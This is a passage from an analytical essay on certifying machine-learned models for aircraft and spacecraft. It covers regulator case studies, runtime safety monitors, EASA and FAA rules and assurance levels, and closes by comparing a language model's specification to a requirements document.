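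People can check such a search by reading a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. But if they read 3,000 and found no incidents, the rule of three implies that up to about one cleared transcript in a thousand could still contain an incident, or 481,000 in all.

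## Case reports from aircraft and spacecraft

Several developers have started to take learned models through the approval process for aircraft, or have rehearsed it in detail. Unlike the experiments on coverage and proofs, these projects apply many rules at once to a single function. A success shows that a learned model can be approved for that function at that assurance level. It is weak evidence about higher levels, where the authority requires more evidence about how the software works internally.

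### A network that suggests a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for a flight. Collins replaced a slow algorithm with a small neural network. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot, who always decides. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the function offered no new capability. The company chose it to test the certification path and worked with the FAA for over a year.

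Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins first sent the FAA a white paper covering the network's design and operational design domain (ODD), the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, a method for showing that a rule is met. They recorded it in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle certification questions that existing guidance doesn't answer. The FAA approved the issue paper, which applies to several of its minimum standards for aircraft equipment. It did not relax the requirements for the network on the grounds that the network was a small part of a larger system.

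After agreement on a method, the developer still has to produce the evidence, and the FAA has to accept it, before a product is approved. Ford said of the certification path that "we proved it could be done", and Bezzecchi and colleagues also conclude that existing processes can certify such algorithms. But neither account reports an approved product that contains the network. Cofer, who co-wrote the second account, also works at Collins.

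The function was also unusually easy to assure. Developers can use the old algorithm to compute the right answer for any input, so they can generate as many test cases as they like. A poor suggestion would mostly waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. By contrast, a network that looks for "No Entry" signs has no such algorithm to copy, and when a network lands an aircraft, its output goes to the controls without a pilot checking it first.

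### A sign reader at level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried DO-178C on a harder function, which was to find and read airport signs in camera images. The aircraft system is hypothetical, but they trained and tested a real network for it. They consider three uses:

| Use | What the system does | Level |
|---|---|---|
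| Flight bag | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns of signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if the pilot doesn't react | C |
| Autonomy | Helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself | B or A |

All three use the same kind of network. The level depends on what happens when the network is wrong, so weights that are acceptable in the first system may be unacceptable in the third.

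For level D, the team considered 11 objectives for development and verification. It left out three, which cover software architecture, program loading and compatibility with the flight computer, because a network needs no special treatment in those areas. The other eight don't require anyone to understand the network's weights, and the team met them by reviewing the requirements and training data and by testing the network.

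The team trained and tested the network on 500 images from a flight simulator, and also tested it on about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network detected more than 99 per cent of the signs in the combined test set, above the required 95 per cent.

That result is weaker than it looks. Even if the network found every sign in 50 real images, the rule of three would only support a miss rate below about 6 per cent, and the requirement allows at most 5. The developers also studied the network's failures on test images, corrected the data and retrained it until it passed, so the final score partly reflects tuning to the test. They calculated "precision" as the share of signs that the network found, so false alarms on ordinary images didn't lower the score. In their tests of poor visibility, they counted both a correct detection and no detection as a pass, so a network that never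 reported anything would have passed them all.

The team presents the real-image test as a demonstration of the concept, and the requirements cover only clear visibility. But the weaknesses matter because DO-178C doesn't rule them out. Its objectives include testing every requirement, and the team covered each with at least one real image. One picture of a sign can't represent many others the way one test of a code branch can, and no level D objective specifies how many pictures are enough.

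### Two networks and a comparison

A year later, the group tried to raise the sign reader to level C. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, analysed 23 further objectives, leaving out those on source code and on general processes such as planning:

| Outcome | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Requirements are verifiable |
| Tested on the trained model instead of the flight program | 4 | The program complies with its low-level requirements |
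| Not met by the network, and justified by the system's architecture | 4 | Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones |
| Left to ordinary methods | 1 | Tests cover the links between software components |

The paper counts the last objective with the four above it, but according to its own analysis, conventional methods can satisfy that objective. The remaining three of those four concern finding derived requirements, covering the low-level requirements with tests, and running every statement. So the network fell short on traceability and coverage, as the gap analyses predicted.

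The team argued that a different architecture could make up for this:

1. Two networks receive each camera image. One has a 19-layer core, and its developer used MATLAB and images from the FlightGear simulator. The other has a 50-layer core, and a different person built it in Python with images from another simulator, X-Plane.
2. Each network reports what class of sign it sees and draws a box around it.
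3. A safety monitor compares the classes and calculates how well the boxes match, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.
4. If the classes agree and the result is at least 0.32, the monitor passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 15 high, but one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 300 square pixels and cover 900 in total, a ratio of 0.33, so the monitor accepts the answer.

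With this arrangement, each network only has to meet level D, while the developers can claim level C for the whole system. The claim depends on the networks failing on different images. Using different tools, designs and programmers should help, but Knight and Leveson's 27 programs also had different authors, and they failed together more often than independence would predict. Both sets of images come from simulators and follow the same data requirements, which specify three airports and a list of weather conditions. If neither simulator draws wet lenses realistically, both networks may fail on images taken through a wet lens.

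The team chose a threshold of 0.32 so that the system would give an answer more than 95 per cent of the time. The argument depends on how often the monitor lets a wrong answer through, which that percentage doesn't measure, and the paper doesn't report how often both networks were wrong together. The statistics behind the threshold also contain a mistake, because the paper gives the match between boxes a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.47.

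The two detectors described earlier each missed 100 signs in 10,000, including 50 that both missed. A monitor that compares their outputs would flag the 100 signs that only one detector missed. It would give the crew no warning about the 50 that both missed, because the outputs would match. The monitor would therefore only halve the number of unflagged misses, from 100 with a single detector to 50.

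Tracing also reveals a gap that no monitor would catch. The system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away, a requirement the team kept for level C, but the data requirements only ask for images taken from 10 to 16 metres. A reviewer who traced the requirement to the data would find the other 69 metres missing, so data-based traceability is useful here even though nobody can trace the weights.

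The developers can't reach level B the same way. ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows two independent items to each be developed one level below the function they share. A level B function would therefore need two level C networks, and neither of these networks met the level C objectives alone. The standard's other option is to develop one item to the function's full level and the other to a lower level. For now, the full-level item would have to be ordinary software.

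### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is conventionally assured software that watches a model in operation and overrides or discards its output. ASTM standard F3269 covers such arrangements on aircraft. The simplest monitors don't need a second network.

Suppose that the autopilot, rather than the pilot, acts on a network's recommended cruising altitude. This version is invented, and Collins has proposed nothing like it. The system could work as follows:

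1. The monitor checks that the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the other inputs are inside the network's ODD.
2. The network recommends 39,000 feet.
3. The monitor looks up the highest safe altitude for the aircraft's weight in a table from the flight manual. It is 37,000 feet.
4. Because 39,000 is more than 37,000, the monitor discards the recommendation, keeps the aircraft at its present altitude and tells the crew.

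The monitor needs only a table and a few comparisons. Developers can trace each line to a requirement, test the code to MC/DC and prove that it never forwards an altitude above the limit. The strict rules work as intended on the monitor, and the network can be wrong about fuel without endangering anyone.

This works only if the monitor can recognise a dangerous answer, although it needn't know the best one, and if there is a safe alternative and enough time to carry it out. Staying at the same altitude is usually safe in cruise, but a few seconds before touchdown the aircraft may have no safe alternative.

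The monitor's required reliability depends on how often the network gives dangerous answers. If the network gives one in 1,000 hours and the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor may miss no more than one dangerous answer in 10,000. To show this by testing, developers would need the monitor to catch all of about 30,000 independent dangerous answers. The altitude check can avoid this test because a proof covers every input, but a monitor that is itself a learned model can't. Safety Nets, the lookup tables that Christensen and colleagues put in front of their collision-avoidance networks, also avoid the test, because the developers have already found every wrong answer at the grid points.

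### Where monitors fail

A monitor for the "No Entry" sign detector would have to detect whether the image contains a sign, which is the detector's own task. If ordinary software could do that reliably, the network would be unnecessary.

The monitor could also use the aircraft's position and an airport map to predict where signs should appear, as long as the map is current and nobody has put up a temporary sign. Dmitriev and colleagues are also evaluating a monitor of the network's neurons. Developers would record the range of each neuron's output during tests on normal images, and in operation the monitor would raise an alarm when outputs fall outside those ranges. This might catch an image unlike any in the tests. Like tests based on surprise, it would probably miss the saboteur's yellow stickers, because they were in the training data.

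Evans reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told a panel that learned models need guardrails. Hardware and software around a model should detect its faults, so that the aircraft can warn the crew and switch to a safer way of operating. Joby uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy system: navigating without GPS, detecting obstacles and recognising terrain. All three are perception tasks, where a model's failures are hardest for an aircraft to detect. The guardrails Durand describes can catch these failures only if the model's output can be checked against another sensor or a database.

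### Daedalean's traffic and landing systems

Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on learning assurance, has tried to certify perception itself. Its best-known product is PilotEye, developed with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne. PilotEye uses a camera and a neural network to look for other aircraft and warn the pilot. According to the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, it also looks for birds, gliders and parachutes.

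Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172, a four-seat aeroplane, at 3.2 kilometres and a small drone at a few hundred yards. If two light aircraft are 3.2 kilometres apart and approach each other head-on at 120 knots each, their pilots have about 26 seconds before they meet. An aircraft flying at the same speed towards a hovering drone 300 yards away would reach it in about four seconds.

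Many aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and Daedalean's traffic detection already combines those signals with the camera. A monitor could use them to detect when the network has missed an aircraft. But birds and parachutes don't usually broadcast anything, so the monitor would have no second source where the camera is most useful. The fallback is better, because a pilot who gets no warning can still look out of the window. This helps explain why Daedalean and Avidyne could aim for level C. Avidyne eventually wants to connect PilotEye to an autopilot, which would weaken that argument.

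Daedalean's other main system guides an aircraft to landing. Scerri (2025) interviewed the company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, about it in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*. The network finds a runway or a helipad marking, such as a large H, in the camera image, and the system calculates the aircraft's position relative to it.

The FAA studied this system with Daedalean and published a report in 2022. The flight tests included runways from the training data and others that were new to the network, and AVweb (2022) reports that the system identified both. The FAA and Daedalean considered the system as a backup for other navigation aids, a role that makes the network easier to monitor because satellite navigation can reveal a large error. Daedalean has since flown a helicopter around a 70-nautical-mile circuit without a satellite signal,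 using the system's cameras to navigate and then to guide the landing. Flying without satellite navigation is a large part of the system's appeal, but it removes the most obvious check on the network.

### Forecasts and approvals

Developers and regulators have been expecting the first approval for years. Aviation Today (2020) reported in February that EASA expected to certify the first AI systems for aircraft in 2025. A roadmap on Daedalean's website, from about 2022, planned for traffic detection and landing guidance to be certified at level C in 2023. An upgrade to level B, for landing the aircraft automatically in an emergency, was to follow in 2024.

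The expected approval dates then slipped. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that Daedalean expected approval of PilotEye by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. At the Paris Airshow in 2025, Gouverneur told Scerri that the company was aiming for the end of that year. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the same date. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, says the first approval will likely go to a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway, and the next to traffic detection, both within 12 months.

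None of these forecasts appears to have come true by December 2026. In October 2025, AOPA wrote that no authority had certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. In January 2026, the defence and aviation company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. In its announcement, Destinus (2026) promised to keep developing civil systems but mentioned no approval. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes proposed rules and demonstrations in September but no approved airborne model. One of the demonstrated systems helps crews compare their options, and its maker stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

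PilotEye's history suggests that Collins's issue paper does not mean a certificate will soon follow. Avidyne applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Daedalean's roadmap records that the FAA issued an issue paper in April 2022 and that EASA issued its equivalent. More than four and a half years later, there is still no sign of a certificate.

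The delay doesn't show that the network is unsafe, because Daedalean has changed owners and both authorities were still working out what evidence to ask for while the application was open. Because of the delay, the strongest aviation cases so far are an agreed method at level D and a university study at level C. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) deals with a more critical function, at level A, but it is a research report, and the FAA has approved no product through it.

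### Learned models in orbit

Spacecraft have carried learned models for years, mostly for tasks where a mistake loses some data. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched PhiSat-1, a shoebox-sized satellite, in September 2020. Its camera could take more pictures than its radio could send, and clouds spoiled many of them. An onboard neural network identified images with more than 70 per cent cloud so that the satellite didn't have to transmit them.

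In ground tests, the network classified about 92 per cent of images correctly. At that rate, out of 1,000 images, it would delete about 10 that were clear enough to keep and send about 70 cloudy ones. Its developers preferred that balance because a cloudy image only wastes transmission time, while the satellite can't recover a picture it has deleted. The network did not control where the satellite pointed or how it used its power.

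In July 2025, JPL tested a model with slightly more authority on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground ahead, and the model checked the photograph for clouds. If the view was clear, the satellite took its planned image when it arrived; otherwise, it skipped the image. The sequence took at most about 90 seconds, too little time to ask an operator on Earth. A wrong answer would still only lose a picture.

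In October 2025, researchers at the University of Würzburg let a neural network control the orientation of InnoCube, a satellite of a few kilograms. They had trained the network in simulation to turn the satellite by changing the speed of spinning wheels inside it. During a pass of about nine minutes, the network turned the satellite to the direction they had chosen. An error could have left the satellite pointing the wrong way, but nobody was on board and the test was short.

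When something goes wrong, most spacecraft can also enter a safe mode, in which simple software turns the solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. Aircraft lack this fallback because they can't stop and wait. A monitor on a spacecraft therefore often has a safe alternative, and it can detect many failures from ordinary measurements, such as a rate of rotation that is too high or a battery that is running down.

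NASA's software rules already require something similar. NPR 7150.2D, the agency's 2022 software engineering requirements, applies to safety-critical and mission-critical software regardless of how it is developed. Such software must check its inputs and outputs, respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazard, and be able to put the system into a safe state. No single software event may start an identified hazard. A project could meet these rules by having a monitor check a learned model's outputs, so that one wrong output can't fire a thruster. NASA also requires full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for safety-critical code, but achieving it would reveal little about the model.

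The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes the standards that ESA and its suppliers use, published a handbook on machine learning in November 2024. The handbook gives guidelines for developing and verifying reliable learned functions. ECSS handbooks only make recommendations, but a contract can make the requirements in ECSS standards binding. A project that follows the handbook therefore still has to show that it meets the ordinary software standards.

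Engineers can also keep a model on the ground. JPL had a language model plan rover drives, and people checked the plans before sending them to Mars. This works when there are hours to spare. In the last minute of a landing, a spacecraft has no safe mode to enter, and no operator can reply in time. If it finds its landing site by camera, it may also have no second source to check the network's output against.

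## What regulators and standards committees accept

Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules for learned models. Their drafts and policies reflect what informed, cautious people are willing to approve, and are not evidence about the models themselves. For example, EASA currently refuses models at levels A and B, but nobody has measured a sharp increase in risk between levels C and B.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA writes general guidance before approving applications, while the FAA starts with individual projects and generalises from them.

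### EASA's W-shaped process

In March 2024, EASA issued the second edition of a concept paper on machine learning. The paper gives applicants an early view of what EASA will probably expect, but EASA warns that it isn't yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can apply parts of it to a particular aircraft through a certification review item, which is EASA's counterpart to the FAA's issue paper.

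EASA sorts systems by how much of the work they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with one, and Level 3 systems may run with nobody present. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up from tests of the code to tests of the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which turns the drawing into a W. For the "No Entry" sign detector, the steps would be roughly these:

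1. The developers write requirements for the warning system and then for the detector, including its operational design domain (ODD).
2. They collect and label images, check them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the network.
4. They test the trained network on new images, still in the training software. This is the peak in the middle of the W.
5. They turn the frozen network into flight software.
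6. They test it again on the flight computer.
7. They connect it to the camera and the alarm, and test the whole system against the original requirements.

The middle test helps locate mistakes. If the network fails at step 4, the fault is probably in the data or the training. If it passes at step 4 but fails at step 6, the fault is in the conversion. Developers can use DO-178C for the code in steps 5 and 6.

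EASA attaches numbered objectives to these steps. DM stands for data management and LM for learning management:

| Objective | What the developer must do | How achievable it looks |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Set requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labels, and check the data against them | Achievable for conditions that somebody has listed |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect operation | Achievable if the tolerable error rate is modest |
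| LM-03 | Identify the training hardware and software, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them | Hard for large training packages, but avoidable |
| LM-04 | Give measurable limits on how well the model generalises | Achievable with test data, but not with theory alone |
| LM-06 | Show that converting the model for flight doesn't make it worse | Achieved for a small helicopter model |

LM-04 is the most troublesome objective. The MLEAP project, managed by EASA, looked for concrete ways to meet such objectives, but the theoretical bounds fell short. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theory with extensive testing, and in practice applicants will have to rely mostly on the testing.

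LM-03 is easier to meet than it looks. Qualifying a package like PyTorch would be a huge task, because qualifying a tool means showing that people can trust its output without checking all of it. But EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the frozen model.

EASA also wants engineers and investigators to understand the model well enough to find faults, and pilots to get enough explanation to decide whether to follow its advice. The system must record data during operation so that the developer can keep checking its safety and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

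### European rules in draft

The concept paper is the basis for binding rules. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for these rules, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the section of the European Union's AI Act on high-risk systems and should maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as covering Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from labeled or unlabeled data.

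The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, will adapt the general requirements to particular areas such as aircraft design, but it had not appeared either. Manufacturers therefore have a draft of the general principles, but not of the changes to the rules they certify aircraft under.

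In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3 systems for the first time. EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still lists this issue as a proposal.

Level 3 systems have no person at hand to catch their mistakes, so their failures tend to be more severe and require a higher assurance level. Much of what the third issue explores is therefore likely to need a higher assurance level than EASA will approve for a model today.

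### A joint standard that stops at level C

EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, so a developer can satisfy both with largely the same evidence. The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International that produced the Statement of Concerns is now writing a standard to do the same for machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The committee presented a draft to the FAA in August 2025. Its slides, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), introduce the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models and the data processing they need, treated as a single unit for assurance. For the sign detector, the constituent would include the code that crops and brightens each camera image, the network, and the code that turns the network's output into a box around the sign.

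The grouping is useful because these parts depend on each other. If the training software brightened every image by 20 per cent and the flight software brightened them by 10 per cent, each piece of code might meet its own requirements while the detector missed signs at dusk. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers can't tell from one part alone whether the flight version is faithful to the trained model, so they have to check after integration.

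A constituent can contain several separate items, for instance if the network runs on its own chip, or it can be part of a larger program. In both cases, the existing software and hardware standards still apply to the ordinary parts, and the new standard covers the gap between those standards and the system's requirements.

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C. It leaves out information security and human factors, which subgroups are studying separately.

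In early 2024, SAE (2024) reported that the work had "robust backing" from EASA, the FAA and the Brazilian authority. But SAE's first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments by the time it ended in April 2025, and the committee was still working through them in August. People evidently read the draft closely, but we can't tell from the number of comments how many readers objected to its main ideas.

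The standard's publication date has slipped from the end of 2025 to June 2026 and then to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page still lists the standard as a draft. It gives mid-2027 as the target for the supporting information and worked examples, so early users may have to interpret the objectives without them.

The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its own rulemaking. It published NPA 2025-07 without it.

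### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, starts from the principle that existing requirements and methods apply to AI except where they prove inadequate. American regulations already require that a system perform its intended function and that its failures be acceptably unlikely or harmless, and the FAA expects those regulations to work for trained models too. But there is no accepted way to show that a trained model complies, because guidance such as DO-178C is written for designs that engineers can trace to their requirements.

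Applicants and the FAA settle the missing parts project by project in issue papers, as Collins did for its cruising altitude function. The FAA planned to turn several such papers into position papers on particular uses, and later into general guidance, but it set no date for the general guidance.

The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. A developer can collect data in service and retrain a learned model, but each new version needs its own assurance. Learning AI has no fixed version to approve, so the FAA treats it as a research topic.

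The FAA wants to gain experience where the risk is low, such as with advisory functions on airliners and with small drones. On a small drone, level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control. Drones could therefore provide evidence about networks that steer an aircraft, years before regulators would allow such networks on airliners. Only some of this evidence would apply to airliners, because small drones fly in different conditions and their operators can accept more crashes.

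The roadmap also calls for treating AI as an algorithm, not as a human. It rules out calling AI a copilot, for example, because that would obscure the fact that the designer remains responsible.

### Six things to know about a model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has said it wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of each model. Bezzecchi and colleagues define the characteristics, and the faulty two-neuron network illustrates them. It should compute y = 2x for x between −2 and 2, but its training data covered only −1 to 1.

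| Characteristic | Meaning | The two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the answers in the modelling data | Perfect match |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD ("intended") and outside it ("unintended") | Correct from −1 to 1, increasingly wrong beyond |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in use | 0.25 on average, if all values from −2 to 2 are equally likely |
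| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the outputs are | 1,000 random tests would put the share of outputs wrong by more than 0.5 at about 25 per cent, give or take 3 points |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | At most 2 for each unit of x |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Fails: they cover half the range |

If a developer reported only precision, this network would look perfect. Expected error and data completeness both reveal the fault without anyone inspecting the neurons.

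However, the FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is weaker than the one behind structural coverage. A sign with the saboteur's sticker, seen in clear daylight, is inside the ODD, so under the FAA's definition missing it counts as an error in the detector's intended behaviour. If one sign in 10,000 has a sticker, missing those signs adds only 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate. An average could mask the effect of a forgotten `bench_mode` line in the same way.

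### Process or product

The FAA objects that the joint standard focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on the resulting model. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025), by the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, assigns learning assurance to the people who write the training software and the model's behaviour to those who train the model. On that view, learning assurance is mostly evidence about a tool, whereas for EASA it covers the data, the training and the resulting performance.

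The university sign reader that reached level D gives the objection some support. Its developers met every objective they considered, even though their way of scoring the network had weaknesses. Requiring a properly defined error rate might have revealed those weaknesses, whereas more paperwork about the training wouldn't have.

SAE and EUROCAE defend the draft in their slides. They argue that the process has objectives that depend on the severity of a failure, and that system-level requirements govern the model's performance. They also argue that the limits on learning methods and assurance levels keep new and poorly understood risks out of the aircraft. They describe the approach as performance-based, since "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

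A defender of process evidence has a stronger argument in the billions of test hours that a rate of 10⁻⁹ requires. The table extends that calculation to levels B and C, again for 95 per cent confidence, no failures and 3,000 flight hours a year for each aircraft:

| Level | Tolerable rate per hour | Hours needed | With 10 test aircraft | With a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 years | 5 weeks |
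| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |

The argument is decisive at level A and strong at level B. It is much weaker at level C, the highest level the joint standard covers, because developers could realistically provide what the FAA asks for there. A developer could install a model on airliners already in service, record its output without showing it to the crew, and collect 300,000 hours in weeks. Someone would still have to establish the right answers, perhaps from satellite positions or by checking a sample of images.

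The good service record of ordinary flight software gives at least some reason to believe that its development process works. Learned models have no such record in certified aircraft, so nobody knows how much a W-shaped process lowers their failure rate. Testing is insufficient at the higher levels, but the process may also be insufficient.

EASA and the FAA differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. EASA's objectives include testing the finished model on independent data. The FAA's list includes data completeness, which no one can judge from the finished weights, so an evaluator has to see how the developers chose and checked the data. They still disagree about whether test results or evidence about the development process should decide approval when the two conflict. A sensible rule would be that success on one cannot excuse failure on the other.

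### Arguing from three properties

A third approach drops the fixed list of objectives. NASA and the FAA have been studying the Overarching Properties, three statements that together are supposed to justify approving any product:

- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want the product to do.
- Correctness: the product does what the requirements say, under foreseeable operating conditions.
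- Innocuity: any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

The developer argues for each property in whatever way suits the product. This is attractive for a neural network because the three statements don't mention source code or branches. Innocuity serves the same main purpose as structural coverage but doesn't prescribe a method. The FAA's roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

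In July 2026, the FAA published a report in which GE engineers tried the approach on an imaginary level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and each wing each feed a unit whose neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system compares the three estimates and steers through the autopilot. In one version a pilot can take over, and in the other there is no pilot.

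The example network is tiny, with about 2,300 weights. Its training set was 179,327 simulated images of a single runway, all from a camera on the right wing. Its squared error was four to six times as large on night images as on morning, afternoon or cloudy ones.

The arguments for intent and correctness are fairly conventional. The requirements must be right, the training data must suit the operating conditions, and the developers must test both the trained network and the version on the aircraft with data that they kept apart from development. The argument for innocuity is more original, since nobody can say which parts of a network the requirements call for:

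1. Safety engineers list every way in which the network's behaviour could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. An ordinary wrong answer to a normal image goes on the list, even though everyone expects some.
2. For each entry, they write a requirement that deals with it. The requirement can apply to the network's own unit or to a system that uses its output.
3. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can do unacceptable harm, whatever that part does.

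The GE engineers acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete. The broad entry for wrong answers helps, because it would cover the yellow stickers even if nobody had thought of them. But the systems downstream then have to catch wrong answers of every kind.

Here the downstream requirement is for the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. If the three networks make the same mistake, their estimates agree and the system announces nothing. That seems likely at night, when all three cameras are pointed at the same dark runway, but the report doesn't estimate how often it would happen. Ten cycles may also be too long. At one image per second, the rate used for the training images, an aircraft rolling at 70 knots would travel about 360 metres before the announcement. In the version without a pilot, no one on board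 would hear the announcement.

The sample requirements have gaps too. They require the network to compute the aircraft's angle to the centreline but not its distance from the centreline, and they set no limit on the error. The GE engineers offer them as illustrations, but as written they would fail the test of intent.

Working at level A led the team to improve its general argument. Unlike an earlier version for a level D function, the new argument relies on help from downstream systems, and it also requires identical image processing in development, testing and flight. The team supplied the structure of a safety case without the evidence that an approval would need. It concludes that the approach shows promise, but that the arguments can't yet be rigorously validated.

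### No agreed route to levels A and B

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA does not accept models at levels A and B because there is little experience with them in operation and no accepted technique for assuring them. EASA also won't lower a model's assurance level merely because the model is a small part of a larger system. It is unclear whether this rules out the argument that two level D networks and a monitor can together support a level C function, since that argument relies on comparing the networks and not on their size.

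The joint committee couldn't agree on guidance for levels A and B either. Its second issue will cover more learning techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but the slides include no commitment to a higher assurance level. The FAA has set no such limit in its roadmap. In 2024 it wrote that, if industry and governments did focused research together, harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems "might be possible in three to five years", or 2027 to 2029.

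EASA says it will revisit its limit as assurance techniques improve. The FAA puts more weight on experience in service, and expects to start with less critical functions and move up to more critical ones. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft could collect enough hours for level B in ten years, provided that the model never failed, was never changed, and operated in the same conditions as the more critical function would. Level A would take a thousand years, so experience alone can't justify using a model at that level.

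Regulators might accept runtime monitors, which the FAA lists among its research topics. An awkward question in the roadmap is why a backup system that can guarantee safe performance shouldn't be used all the time. The best answer is that the backup is often less useful, as when it simply keeps the aircraft at its present altitude. But for a function like runway alignment, where doing nothing is dangerous, a backup good enough for level A might make the network unnecessary.

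The GE engineers want a way to assign failure probabilities to learned models, as safety engineers do for sensors, so that the rest of the system can allow for the models' failures. They also ask how to test whether data represent a complex environment, and how to detect a model's failures during operation.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, recommend that the FAA and EASA run joint projects and recognize more of each other's findings. Otherwise, companies may have to certify the same model twice, at a cost that could keep it off aircraft. This cooperation would help most at levels C and D, where acceptable evidence already exists and the authorities mainly disagree about its form.

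## Large language models and the code they write

The first issue of the joint standard covers only supervised learning, so it won't apply to large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text and then by trial and error. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still counted language models among the "emerging technologies" it wanted to discuss with industry.

A language model could be part of an aircraft's systems, or it could be used on the ground to write ordinary flight software. The existing rules for flight software fit the second use far better.

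### The Model Spec as a requirements document

Flight software development starts from requirements. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

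Some of the Model Spec's guidance could serve as a software requirement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the Spec, gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business. Two testers who read this would agree on which answers are right, which is what OpenAI aims for.

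Other guidance would fail, such as a passage on angry emails in the October version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI notes there that a user might later regret sending such an email, and that the model can point this out "when appropriate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A tester with a particular email can't work out the expected result from those words. OpenAI leaves such gaps on purpose. It wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

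This is reasonable for an assistant that people use for almost anything, since no list of rules could anticipate every request. But when a programmer fills a gap under DO-178C, the safety engineers see the resulting derived requirement, whereas nobody records the choices a language model makes when it fills gaps across many conversations.

### No list of conditions

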